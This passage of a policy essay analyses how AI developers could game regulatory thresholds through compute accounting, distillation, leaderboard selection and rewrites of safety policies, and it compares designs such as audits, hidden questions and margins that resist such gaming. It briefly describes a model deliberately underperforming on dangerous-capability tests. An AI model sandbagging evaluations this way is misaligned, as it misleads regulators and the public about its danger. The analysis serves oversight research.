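| Model expansion: add untrained parameters to a trained model | 20–76% | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10²⁴, or to 2 × 10²⁴ to be cautious |
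| Inference: use more compute for each answer | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer | Convert the extra compute into training compute and add it |

Fine-tuning was a gap mainly in President Biden's executive order, which didn't specify whether it counted toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer that trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and later fine-tuned it on general data with another 5 × 10²⁵ could have argued that neither run crossed the threshold, even though the total did. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, and California's SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

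Pistillo and Villalobos don't want regulators to count every small adjustment, since the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. They therefore look for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model better in general. In published experiments, a model's prediction error varied randomly by about 1 percent, so they require an improvement of 2 percent. Error falls roughly with the 0.15th power of compute, which means multiplying the compute by:

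0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 percent more compute, which they round up to 15.

This fix leaves a small gap. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tune it with another 14 percent, for a total of about 1.03 × 10²⁶, and the fine-tuning would not count. The calculation also concerns general ability, while a dangerous skill may be narrow. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks for 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

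Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer could train a teacher model above the threshold, keep it in-house and release only a student model that learns from its outputs. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a note for the law firm Fenwick, describes a European version in which the teacher never enters the EU market. Harned adds that this might not work, because the AI Act also allows classification by benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission would still have to notice the student model before it could classify it on those grounds.

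Covering every student of a teacher above the threshold would close this route, provided that regulators know about the teacher. But a student can also learn from a teacher below the threshold. To cover that case, Pistillo and Villalobos would divide the threshold by ten for all reused models. Ten is a rough figure, because the amount of compute saved varies. A single divisor would therefore be too strict for some students and too lenient for others. In one experiment they cite, the best students matched ordinary models with 2.5 times less compute. In another, distillation took 50 times less compute than training the teacher.

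Model expansion raises a similar problem with smaller numbers. A developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model, then trains the larger model. It learns faster than a new model of the same size because part of it is already trained. In Europe, the compute for both stages probably counts toward the 10²⁵ threshold, so the developer would gain only if the total stayed below that threshold while the model performed like one trained with compute above it.

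Pistillo and Villalobos would treat a model trained with 10²⁴ operations as one trained with 10²⁶ if it used 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute (the compute used to run a trained model) per answer. For most tasks, the benefit levels off beyond that point. In mathematics and coding it continues, and 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

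Cost discourages developers from shifting compute from training to inference to stay under a training-compute threshold, because they pay for training once but for inference with every answer. Cost deters an attacker less if they need only one excellent answer, such as a working way into a bank's network. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would also be awkward, because customers can often choose how long a model reasons, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

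Measuring training compute one model at a time misses some combinations of models. Harned describes an experiment in which researchers connected six openly available models so that each could build on the others' answers. Together they beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a benchmark, although each had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

### The one-third rule for modified models

The AI Act places duties on a model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 10²⁵. If the company can't find out how much compute was used to train the original, the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

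The rule protects the many small companies that adapt a model for their customers and couldn't assess it for systemic risk. But because the limit scales with the size of the original model, a company that starts with a larger model can modify it more before any duties apply. It can add up to 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to a model trained with 10²⁵, and up to 3.3 × 10²⁵ to one trained with 10²⁶. The larger amount would be enough to put a new model over the threshold for systemic risk.

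Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification changes the hazard. Removing a model's refusals takes very little training, while teaching it another language may take a lot. A company could therefore make the model more dangerous and stay below the one-third limit without intending to avoid it.

The 15 percent figure proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos has a different purpose, which is to decide when extra training should count towards a model's total compute. A regulator could use it alongside the one-third figure, which would decide who is responsible for the model. With either figure, the regulator would have to watch for companies that split one large modification into several smaller ones. Pistillo and Villalobos address this by adding the smaller modifications together.

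### Looking for avoidance in the compute data

Regulators might not find out if a developer used one of these techniques to avoid a threshold. Ansari notes that the EU rules and the former American order both relied on developers' self-reported compute figures. Neither government had an independent technical way to verify the figures, discover undisclosed training runs or detect distillation.

Researchers could look for bunching just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, as Garicano and colleagues did for French firms with 49 employees, but they would need better data than outsiders usually have. Pistillo and Villalobos note that many developers don't publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. An estimate that may be off by a factor of two can't distinguish a model at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP from one at 1.1 × 10²⁵. Even the Commission's records may be too imprecise, since it accepts errors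 of up to 30 percent.

A developer may also have good commercial reasons to use less compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could get better results for its money by putting more reinforcement learning and other late-stage training into a smaller model. That would have made sense without any government compute threshold, so the decline isn't evidence of gaming.

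A change in behaviour when a threshold changes would be more convincing evidence. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶, for example, and models that had clustered just below the old threshold were followed by a cluster just below the new one, more efficient training methods alone could hardly explain the shift.

### Leaderboards reward high scores and danger tests low ones

There is more evidence of companies influencing test results, but most of it comes from leaderboards, where a high score helps sell a model. On a danger test, a low score helps the developer avoid obligations. Some methods can work for both, such as testing many versions and publishing the most favourable result. Others can only raise a score or only lower it. For example, a model that has seen the questions in advance scores higher, which on a danger test would make it look more dangerous than it is.

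The most detailed study is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues. It examines Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. The researchers analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a few companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

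With that many versions, luck alone can raise the best score considerably. If 27 equally good versions have ratings with random errors of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points above the true value, on average. In practice the versions differ in quality, so some of the gain is real, and votes collected after the release will gradually remove the part that was luck.

The large companies also received more of the comparison data. The study estimates that Google received 19.2 percent of it and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. A developer can use this data to learn what visitors like. In the study's experiments, training on it improved a model's results on a related test by up to 112 percent. The model may have become more pleasant to use, but such a specific gain is weak evidence of general ability.

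The platform's operators replied that their policy on private testing was public, that any provider could submit as many models as it liked, and that the study contained errors, including in its figure for the share of open models. Some of the researchers, including the compute-threshold critic Sara Hooker, worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Both sides accept that companies tested versions privately, but they disagree about whether this was unfair. Nobody has shown that the platform meant to favour anyone.

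Meta's intent is clearer with Llama 4. Meta submitted an experimental version, optimised for conversation, to the leaderboard, where it ranked second. The version the public could download ranked far lower. The leaderboard's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected. A developer that could choose which version to submit to a danger test could make the same substitution, for instance by providing one with more safety training than customers would get.

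OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified shows that a score can also be inaccurate without anyone gaming it. The benchmark has 500 problems from real software projects and uses automated tests to check a model's solutions. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

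Faulty tests make a model look less capable than it is, while problems it has already seen make it look more capable. The two errors may partly cancel out, but the final score doesn't show by how much. Because the projects are public, their code could easily end up in a developer's training data by accident, so I count the contamination as consistent with gaming but fairly weak evidence of it.

A model can also get a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities by deliberately performing below its ability, whether or not its developer trained it to. Unlike an inflated leaderboard score, this would leave the public with a model more dangerous than its score suggests.

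### Organisations that assess themselves

When an organisation fills in its own assessment, it can change the score by choosing a more favourable answer. In Canada, a federal department with 60 mitigation points needs two more to qualify for the 15 percent deduction, which may bring its system down a level. It might gain them by improving its safeguards, or by answering "yes" for a half-finished one.

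The published forms show only a department's answers, so an auditor would have to check them against the department's own records. An easier check, which doesn't need those records, would be to count how many departments have mitigation scores of 62 or slightly more. An unusually large number would suggest that departments aim for the deduction, though some may have added real safeguards to get it. Gaming of the Canadian form is only a possibility until someone does this work.

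AI companies have similar freedom when they test their own models. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. The index found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay their outside testers, and other companies disclose little about how free their testers are to publish. OpenAI also indicated that outside testing was completed only after the model had been in broad internal use for some time.

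This means that few people could tell if a company reported a false result, though none of it shows that one did. Payment alone isn't damning, since companies in many industries pay their auditors. The greater problem is a tester that depends on the developer for both money and permission to publish.

### Changing the rule instead of the score

Companies that set their own thresholds can also rewrite the policy. The index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous levels, which the reviewers called a "moving goalpost".

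OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to what other developers release. To do so, it must publicly acknowledge the change, establish that the overall risk of severe harm doesn't increase, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. According to one reviewer, Google DeepMind effectively cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta has also backed away from its own. The reviewer worried that if every company may relax its rules when a competitor does, all of them could end up with weaker rules.

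The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter limits on AI, and its reviewers' grades are judgements. But the companies publish their policies, so readers can compare the old and new wording themselves.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry. Those recommendations now include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model.

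In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
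- Governments had been slow to act. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to require safeguards too.
- Some of the safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its highest level of security as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

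*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports a further justification that Anthropic gave for changing its policy. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have meant very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic was thus describing, from its own experience, the same incentive as in the threshold model. Its description is not evidence that it acted on the incentive. In May 2025, when Anthropic was unsure whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the higher threshold, it applied the stronger safeguards anyway.

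Williams and Freund criticized the new policy at first but became more positive. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months that also covers some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic would probably never have paused, and they preferred an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would break.

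Anthropic's old promise was weaker than it looked. The original 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional. Version 3.0 therefore weakened the policy and also made an existing loophole much more visible.

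The new version also changed some of the thresholds. One old threshold applied to a model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, and reaching it would have required a written case that the company had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had previously used this to define a higher level, so a model can now become considerably more useful for AI research before it reaches a threshold.

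Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and radiological weapons without explaining why. Anthropic still covers cyberattacks in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it wrote to meet its legal obligations, but anyone who reads only the better-known policy would miss this.

### Recalibration, or moving the line to avoid crossing it

Changing a threshold is often right, for instance when models above it prove harmless. But a company trying to escape its own rule will usually also claim to have learned something.

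It helps to distinguish new information about the hazard from new information about the burden of the safeguards. Of Anthropic's reasons, only the ambiguity of the tests concerns the hazard, and it doesn't suggest that the models are safer than Anthropic had thought. Slow government action and the difficulty of building safeguards on its own may be good reasons for a company not to make a promise, but they don't suggest that the danger begins at a higher level of ability.

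A change is also easier to trust if the company makes it long before any of its models are near the threshold. Anthropic says that it restructured its policy before reaching the higher safety levels, but also that some of its models had "clearly approached" the existing thresholds. The timing therefore fits both a revision made in advance and one made because models were nearing a threshold. I think version 3.0 is consistent with moving the threshold, but it matters that Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons.

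An earlier revision came closer to a release, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger ASL-3 protections. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates that revision, version 2.2, to 14 May 2025. Version 2.2 narrowed the group of insiders that ASL-3 security was supposed to stop from stealing a model. Anthropic may have discovered, while preparing the protections, that the original requirement was impractical. But the company was about to have to meet that requirement, and the change made it easier to comply.

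Outsiders could more easily judge a company's changes to its own thresholds if it had said in advance what evidence would lead it to raise or lower them. When BIS changed its chip rule in 2023, it had an obvious reason to tighten the rule, because Nvidia was selling chips designed to fall just outside it. A company that rewrites its own policy sets the rule, as BIS did, and is also bound by it, as Nvidia was. A strict threshold will hurt the company much sooner than a lax one will.

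## Ways to make a threshold harder to game

Nvidia slowed down the A800's interconnect because the export rule's restrictions all took effect at one published number. A regulator could instead phase in restrictions over a range of values, keep the threshold secret, or prevent a single favourable measurement from deciding whether a rule applies. Each of these makes some kind of gaming harder, but usually also burdens developers who weren't going to game anything.

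### Spreading the cost over a range of scores

In the small model, developers planning scores from 50 to 80 would pay $0.2 million per point for coaching that lowers the measured score, to avoid $6 million in obligations that begin at 50. If the regulator instead phased in the same obligations evenly between 50 and 90, each point would add $0.15 million in obligations. A developer planning a score of 60 would face $1.5 million in obligations and would have to spend $2 million on coaching to avoid them, so it would report 60. Coaching would also cost more than it saves at every other score in the range.

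In general, if obligations costing F build up over w points, gaming at a cost of c per point doesn't pay when:

F / w < c

If F is 6 and c is 0.2, the range has to be wider than 30 points. If the obligations came to $12 million, it would have to be wider than 60 points, so on a scale that ends at 100 the regulator would have to start the range below 40, where systems are fairly harmless.

The regulator also has to know c. If coaching costs only $0.1 million per point, a developer planning a score of 90 will spend $4 million to lower it to 50 and save $6 million. Rerunning an automated test and reporting the best result may cost almost nothing, and no schedule is gradual enough to discourage that.

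Phasing in also stops developers from making real reductions in the hazard, which cost $1 million per point but now save only $0.15 million. The regulator gets scores that haven't been gamed, but not safer systems. Moderately dangerous systems also face fewer obligations, since a system scoring 60 carries only a quarter of them.

Some duties can't be divided. A developer can run 20 hours of tests instead of 80, but it can't half-release a model, and locking half the doors of a data centre doesn't make it half as secure. The regulator can introduce such duties one at a time, at successively higher scores. If four duties cost $1.5 million each and start at scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80, developers will still game scores that fall within 7.5 points above each step, but they won't understate any score by much more than that. Staggering the duties helps much less if one of them, such as a pause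 in development, accounts for most of the cost.

The argument for phasing in duties as risk increases is mainly theoretical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) observes that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds impose sharp boundaries. Canada's four impact levels seem to add duties step by step, but under the 2023 requirements, the need for a human decision-maker took effect all at once between Level II and Level III.

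### Gates and several triggers

A gate stops a developer from using paperwork to lower an average risk score, because good results elsewhere can't offset a failure on the gated input. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a gate on every input. An assessor would rate one use of an AI system in one country from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment with human goals and professional norms, effects on third parties, human control, and auditability. The system could operate only if every rating reached its own threshold.

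Suppose all five thresholds are 70 and a hospital AI system scores 95, 90, 90, 40 and 90, with the 40 for control. Its average is 81, but the gate keeps it out of the hospital because its control score is below 70. Better logs won't change that. The developer has to make the override and the shutdown work, or at least get a better result on the control test.

That last possibility is the weakness of a gate. A developer with 66 for control now has a strong reason to gain four more points there, and no reason to improve anything that has already passed. If the control test is easy to coach for, the gate only directs developers' coaching toward that test. Adding gates also makes a sound system more likely to fail by chance. If each of five tests wrongly fails a sound system 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 23 percent of sound systems will fail at least one.

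Nobody has tested Saparning's scheme, and its definitions need work. It defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but requires the risk rating to be *above* the threshold, which makes sense only if a higher rating means a safer system. It also relies on cryptographic hashes, which can show whether anyone has altered a log since the developer submitted it, but not whether the log was accurate to begin with.

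A regulator can also set several triggers and apply the obligations when a system meets any one of them. This is harder to game than requiring all of them at once. The 2022 chip rule covered only chips that had two properties together, so Nvidia could escape it by changing one. Under the 2023 version, either of two properties was enough.

For AI models, the usual suggestion is to keep the compute threshold and add different kinds of triggers. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the EU rules, the revoked American order and Britain's emerging code all ignore the compute a model uses while answering. The EU already has a second route because it can designate models under Annex XIII.

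If a compute threshold misses 30 percent of dangerous models and a capability test misses 20 percent, a rule that flags models caught by either one misses only 6 percent, provided their errors are independent. Both would miss a small model that learned from a larger one and was also trained to do badly on the test. Using both also produces more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless models, together they flag 19 percent, again assuming independent errors.

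A trigger based on how people run a model would depend less on its training, but would be harder to enforce. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling AI systems in use and finds that 15 use technology already in commercial service. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### A classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It calls for a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model they are working on is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those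 partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or create enforceable rights.

*Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) explains that classification keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Classification also makes it harder for a developer to aim just below the threshold. In the small model, suppose a developer thinks the secret threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 90. Each point it takes off its score has a 1 in 40 chance of saving $6 million, worth $0.15 million on average. This is the same incentive as under the gradual schedule, so coaching at $0.2 million per point again costs more than it saves. A secret threshold can therefore discourage gaming when duties are indivisible and can't be phased in, at least for a developer that cares only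 about its average cost.

But the uncertainty shrinks quickly. If the developer submits a model that scores 70 and learns that it isn't covered, the threshold must be somewhere between 70 and 90. Each point in that range is now worth $0.3 million, which makes coaching profitable. The order lets the government share its assessments with developers as appropriate, so a company that submits five models a year could soon have a fair idea of where the threshold is, while a newcomer would have none.

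The framework may have given large companies a similar head start. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that the preview had largely left out open-source developers and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework.

The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August, but it wouldn't disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The campaign group Protect Democracy sued for the records and obtained 132 pages, which reveal the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework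 has been partly revealed*). On 13 October the framework was still unpublished, and outsiders didn't know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the secrecy has prevented any gaming. If the scheme is voluntary, a developer can also simply not submit its model, which is easier than gaming the threshold. Whether it takes that risk depends on how the government might respond, and after the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, few companies will have assumed they could refuse without consequences.

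### Hidden questions and random checks

An evaluator can publish the threshold and keep only the test questions secret. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme that tests models on data withheld from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Developers can't train a model on hidden questions and, more usefully, hiding them reduces the kind of accidental contamination that made SWE-bench Verified unreliable.

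Hidden questions protect leaderboards better than they protect danger tests. A developer that wants a high score gains a lot from knowing the questions, but one that wants a low score can train its model to do badly at virology in general, and the model will then do badly even on questions that nobody has seen before. Hidden questions catch only cruder gaming, in which the model fails the published items but answers similar new ones correctly. If the evaluator sends hidden questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can also read them in its logs, so the evaluator has to keep writing new ones or run the model elsewhere.

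A regulator can make coaching more expensive by choosing tests at random. Suppose it publishes ten tests of the same hazard and draws one for each model. If a developer has to coach separately for each test at $0.2 million per point, coaching for all ten costs $2 million per point. A real reduction in the hazard costs $1 million per point and improves all ten results, so it is cheaper. This works only if the tests are different enough that coaching for one doesn't improve results on the others.

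Random audits let a regulator examine a few developers closely instead of all of them superficially. Suppose there are 40 developers and the penalty for gaming is $60 million. A light check of each one might have a 5 percent chance of finding gaming, which makes the expected penalty $3 million. Thorough audits of four developers, chosen at random, might find it 90 percent of the time. A developer that games its score then has a 9 percent chance of being caught, and the expected penalty is $5.4 million. If the obligations cost $6 million, gaming is worthwhile for planned scores from 50 to 65 under the light checks, but from 50 to 53 under the thorough audits.

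Some field evidence supports combining random checks with independent auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat that chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone else repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Chimney smoke is much easier to measure than a language model's capabilities, but the auditors' incentive problem is the same.

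### How much secrecy the theory supports

*Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives the clearest theoretical case for hiding how people's work will be rewarded. In its model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, while the employer wants effort on both. If the employer announces how much it will pay for each, the worker can concentrate on whichever task gives the better return. Under an opaque scheme, the employer pays more for one task but doesn't reveal which until the work is finished. A worker who dislikes risk then hedges by doing some of each.

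The company with ten safety staff from the earlier example would have less reason to move four people from one task to the other if it didn't know whether the regulator would score refusals or monitoring. But opacity also adds risk, and in the model the employer has to compensate the worker for not knowing what the pay will be. Opacity is better only under certain conditions, such as when the employer badly needs both tasks done and the worker has only a weak preference between them.

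This supports a narrower kind of secrecy than a classified benchmark, because the worker knows what both tasks are and that either might count for more. A developer that doesn't know which abilities the NSA measures can't hedge between them, so much of the benefit disappears while the risk remains.

Critics of the American framework worry mostly about power, not incentives. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may review dangerous models before release, but wants developers to be able to predict before training ends whether a model will need review. The government would also have to give written reasons, finish within a maximum period and allow an appeal to a different authority. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Hickok adds that the order requires no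 unclassified reports to Congress and gives no role to the government's own auditors.

De Mooy cites export control as a precedent. For decades, the government has published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Nvidia designed the A800 around a published threshold of this kind, which makes export control an awkward precedent. De Mooy acknowledges that developers can stay below a compute threshold, and recommends using one only as a screen, alongside capability tests, checks for later changes to the model, and incident reports.

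A regulator could publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence and the result of each case, and keep only the test questions secret. Developers could then plan for a review and contest the outcome without being able to rehearse the test. Someone on the appeal body would have to see the questions, and some questions would probably leak, so the evaluator would have to replace them more often.

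### Less weight on inputs that are easy to change

Ways to protect a score include hiding its weights, or publishing them but relying less on whatever developers can most easily change. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) shows why the second approach can make a score more accurate, even though it deliberately ignores some of the information.

Suppose a regulator estimates a system's true score by multiplying the measured score by a weight b and adding a constant. The higher the weight, the more a developer gains by pushing up or down the measurement, so the more it pushes. If some developers are much better at this than others, the measured scores increasingly show who is good at gaming. When skill at gaming is unrelated to the true score, a simple version of the result is:

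average squared error = (1 − b)² × V + b⁴ × G

V is the variance of the true scores, and G is the variance that gaming would add to the measured scores at a weight of 1. The first term is the loss from ignoring good information, and the second is the damage from gaming. The second grows so fast because developers game more when the weight is higher, and more of that gaming reaches the estimate.

If V and G are both 100, a weight of 1 gives a typical error of 10 points. A regulator that kept refitting the weight to the latest data would settle at about 0.68, with a typical error of 5.6. The best weight is lower still, at about 0.59, with an error of 5.4. Once the regulator uses 0.59, developers game less and the data become cleaner, so refitting would now raise the weight to 0.74, and the gaming would return. The regulator therefore has to keep the lower weight even while its own data seem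 to favor a higher one.

For the same reason, a score with several inputs should give more weight to those that are expensive to fake. If faking a point costs $0.1 million for documentation and $1 million for capability, documentation should count for less unless it provides a lot of information about the hazard. RiskRubric gives five of its six pillars the same weight, although a developer can probably improve some of them far more cheaply than others. The result applies most directly to decisions that change gradually with the score. With a single sharp threshold, an input with a small weight can still be worth gaming if it is enough to move a system across the threshold. Giving an input very little weight also leaves developers little reason to improve it honestly.

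### Margins and scheduled changes

A safety margin requires a developer to beat the threshold by an amount that reflects the test's uncertainty. Saparning proposes that in safety-critical uses, the lower end of each rating's confidence interval must be above the threshold. If the threshold is 70 and the standard error is 3 points, a system would need to score about 76 for its 95 percent interval to be above the threshold.

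A margin above the threshold is very effective against picking the best of several tests. If a system has a true score of 68, a developer that runs three tests and reports the best will reach the threshold of 70 about 58 percent of the time, but will reach a required score of 76 only about 1 percent of the time. The developer also benefits from more precise testing, because halving the standard error lowers the required score to 73. But a sound system with a true score of 73 would reach 76 on the original test only about 16 percent of the time. A margin also doesn't stop coaching, although the coaching has to raise the score by six more points.

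Saparning's rule is a proposal, and no regulator uses it. The nearest equivalent in practice is Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4. Any error a margin introduces is on the side of caution, as with the raise-only rule in Anthropic's jailbreak scale.

Recalibration deals with gaming that developers learn over time. If training became twice as efficient every year, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years to catch models with the same abilities. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to be able to replace the metric as well as the number. Recalibrating on a fixed schedule also makes it harder for a company or government to wait until a model is about to cross the threshold and then find a reason to move it.

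California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so this mechanism had not been tested at the end of 2026. The legislature would still have to act on the advice. The EU can change its threshold more easily but has no fixed date for doing so.

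Developers can also exploit timing, for example by releasing a model a month before a stricter threshold applies. If the regulator bases next year's threshold on this year's results, developers also have a reason to hold back good results.

### Triggers that apply to the developer

Most techniques for lowering a compute count work on one model at a time, so they don't help a developer avoid a trigger based on its total revenue or research spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for triggers of this kind in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, with spending on AI research as one option.

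California's $500 million revenue condition has applied since January 2026. Reducing revenue to get below it is expensive. A company at $530 million would have to turn away $30 million in sales, though it might delay some of them until the following year. Because the law counts affiliates' revenue, a company can't easily avoid the condition by moving AI development into a small subsidiary. But it can still escape the stricter duties by staying below the compute threshold.

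Bommasani and colleagues advise against general company-level thresholds. They point out that DeepSeek built an influential model as a small company, and that even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. The rules could also cover a large bank that is only experimenting with AI. A threshold based on AI research spending would exclude the bank but still miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. It would also depend on accounting choices, such as whether an engineer's salary counts as research.

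### Evaluators who see the raw results

Several of these designs fail if the developer decides what the regulator sees. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York, under which companies decided whether they were covered. Many published nothing, and nobody could tell whether they were breaking the law or exempt from it.

An evaluator with access to raw results could find the test runs the developer left out and recalculate a score under different rules, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. An easier but partial fix is to require the developer to declare in advance which run will count.

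The current American example was only beginning to take shape at the end of 2026. In September six companies signed a White House accord that calls for independent audits or evaluations. The one-page document creates no enforceable federal duty, according to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The announced terms don't include access to raw results. Each company also hires its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

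Government evaluators would have fewer commercial ties, but they also need money and independence. The American testing centre, formerly CAISI, had no permanent head in November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press investigation cited in N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA*. Its annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Access to raw results also creates a new danger, because the evaluator's computers would hold detailed records of how to get harmful output from the most capable models.

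### How the designs compare

| Design | Gaming it blocks | New weakness | Effect on predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phased obligations | Small changes that avoid a large cost | Fails if gaming is very cheap or duties can't be divided | Good, since costs rise gradually |
| Gates | Offsetting a bad input with a good one | Effort concentrates on the gated input | Good if published, though errors add up |
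| Several triggers | Changing only the one input that counts | More false alarms | Lower, since there is more to check |
| Secret threshold | Aiming just below the line | Repeat applicants learn where it is | Poor, especially for newcomers |
| Hidden questions | Training on the exact test | Questions leak, and general underperformance still works | Fair if the subjects are public |
| Random audits | Leaving out or falsifying results | Needs large penalties and skilled auditors | Rules are clear, but who gets audited is not |
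| Less weight on easily changed inputs | Cheap improvements to the score | Discards some real information | Good if the weights are fixed |
| Safety margin | Picking a lucky test result | Burdens sound systems near the line | Good if the margin is published |
| Scheduled recalibration | Exploiting an outdated threshold | Rushed releases and withheld results | Dates are known, but future thresholds aren't |
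| Developer-level trigger | Splitting or shrinking individual models | Misses small developers of dangerous models | Good, since companies track their finances |
| Outside evaluators with raw results | Selective reporting | Auditors may depend on the developer, and data may leak | Good if they use a common standard |
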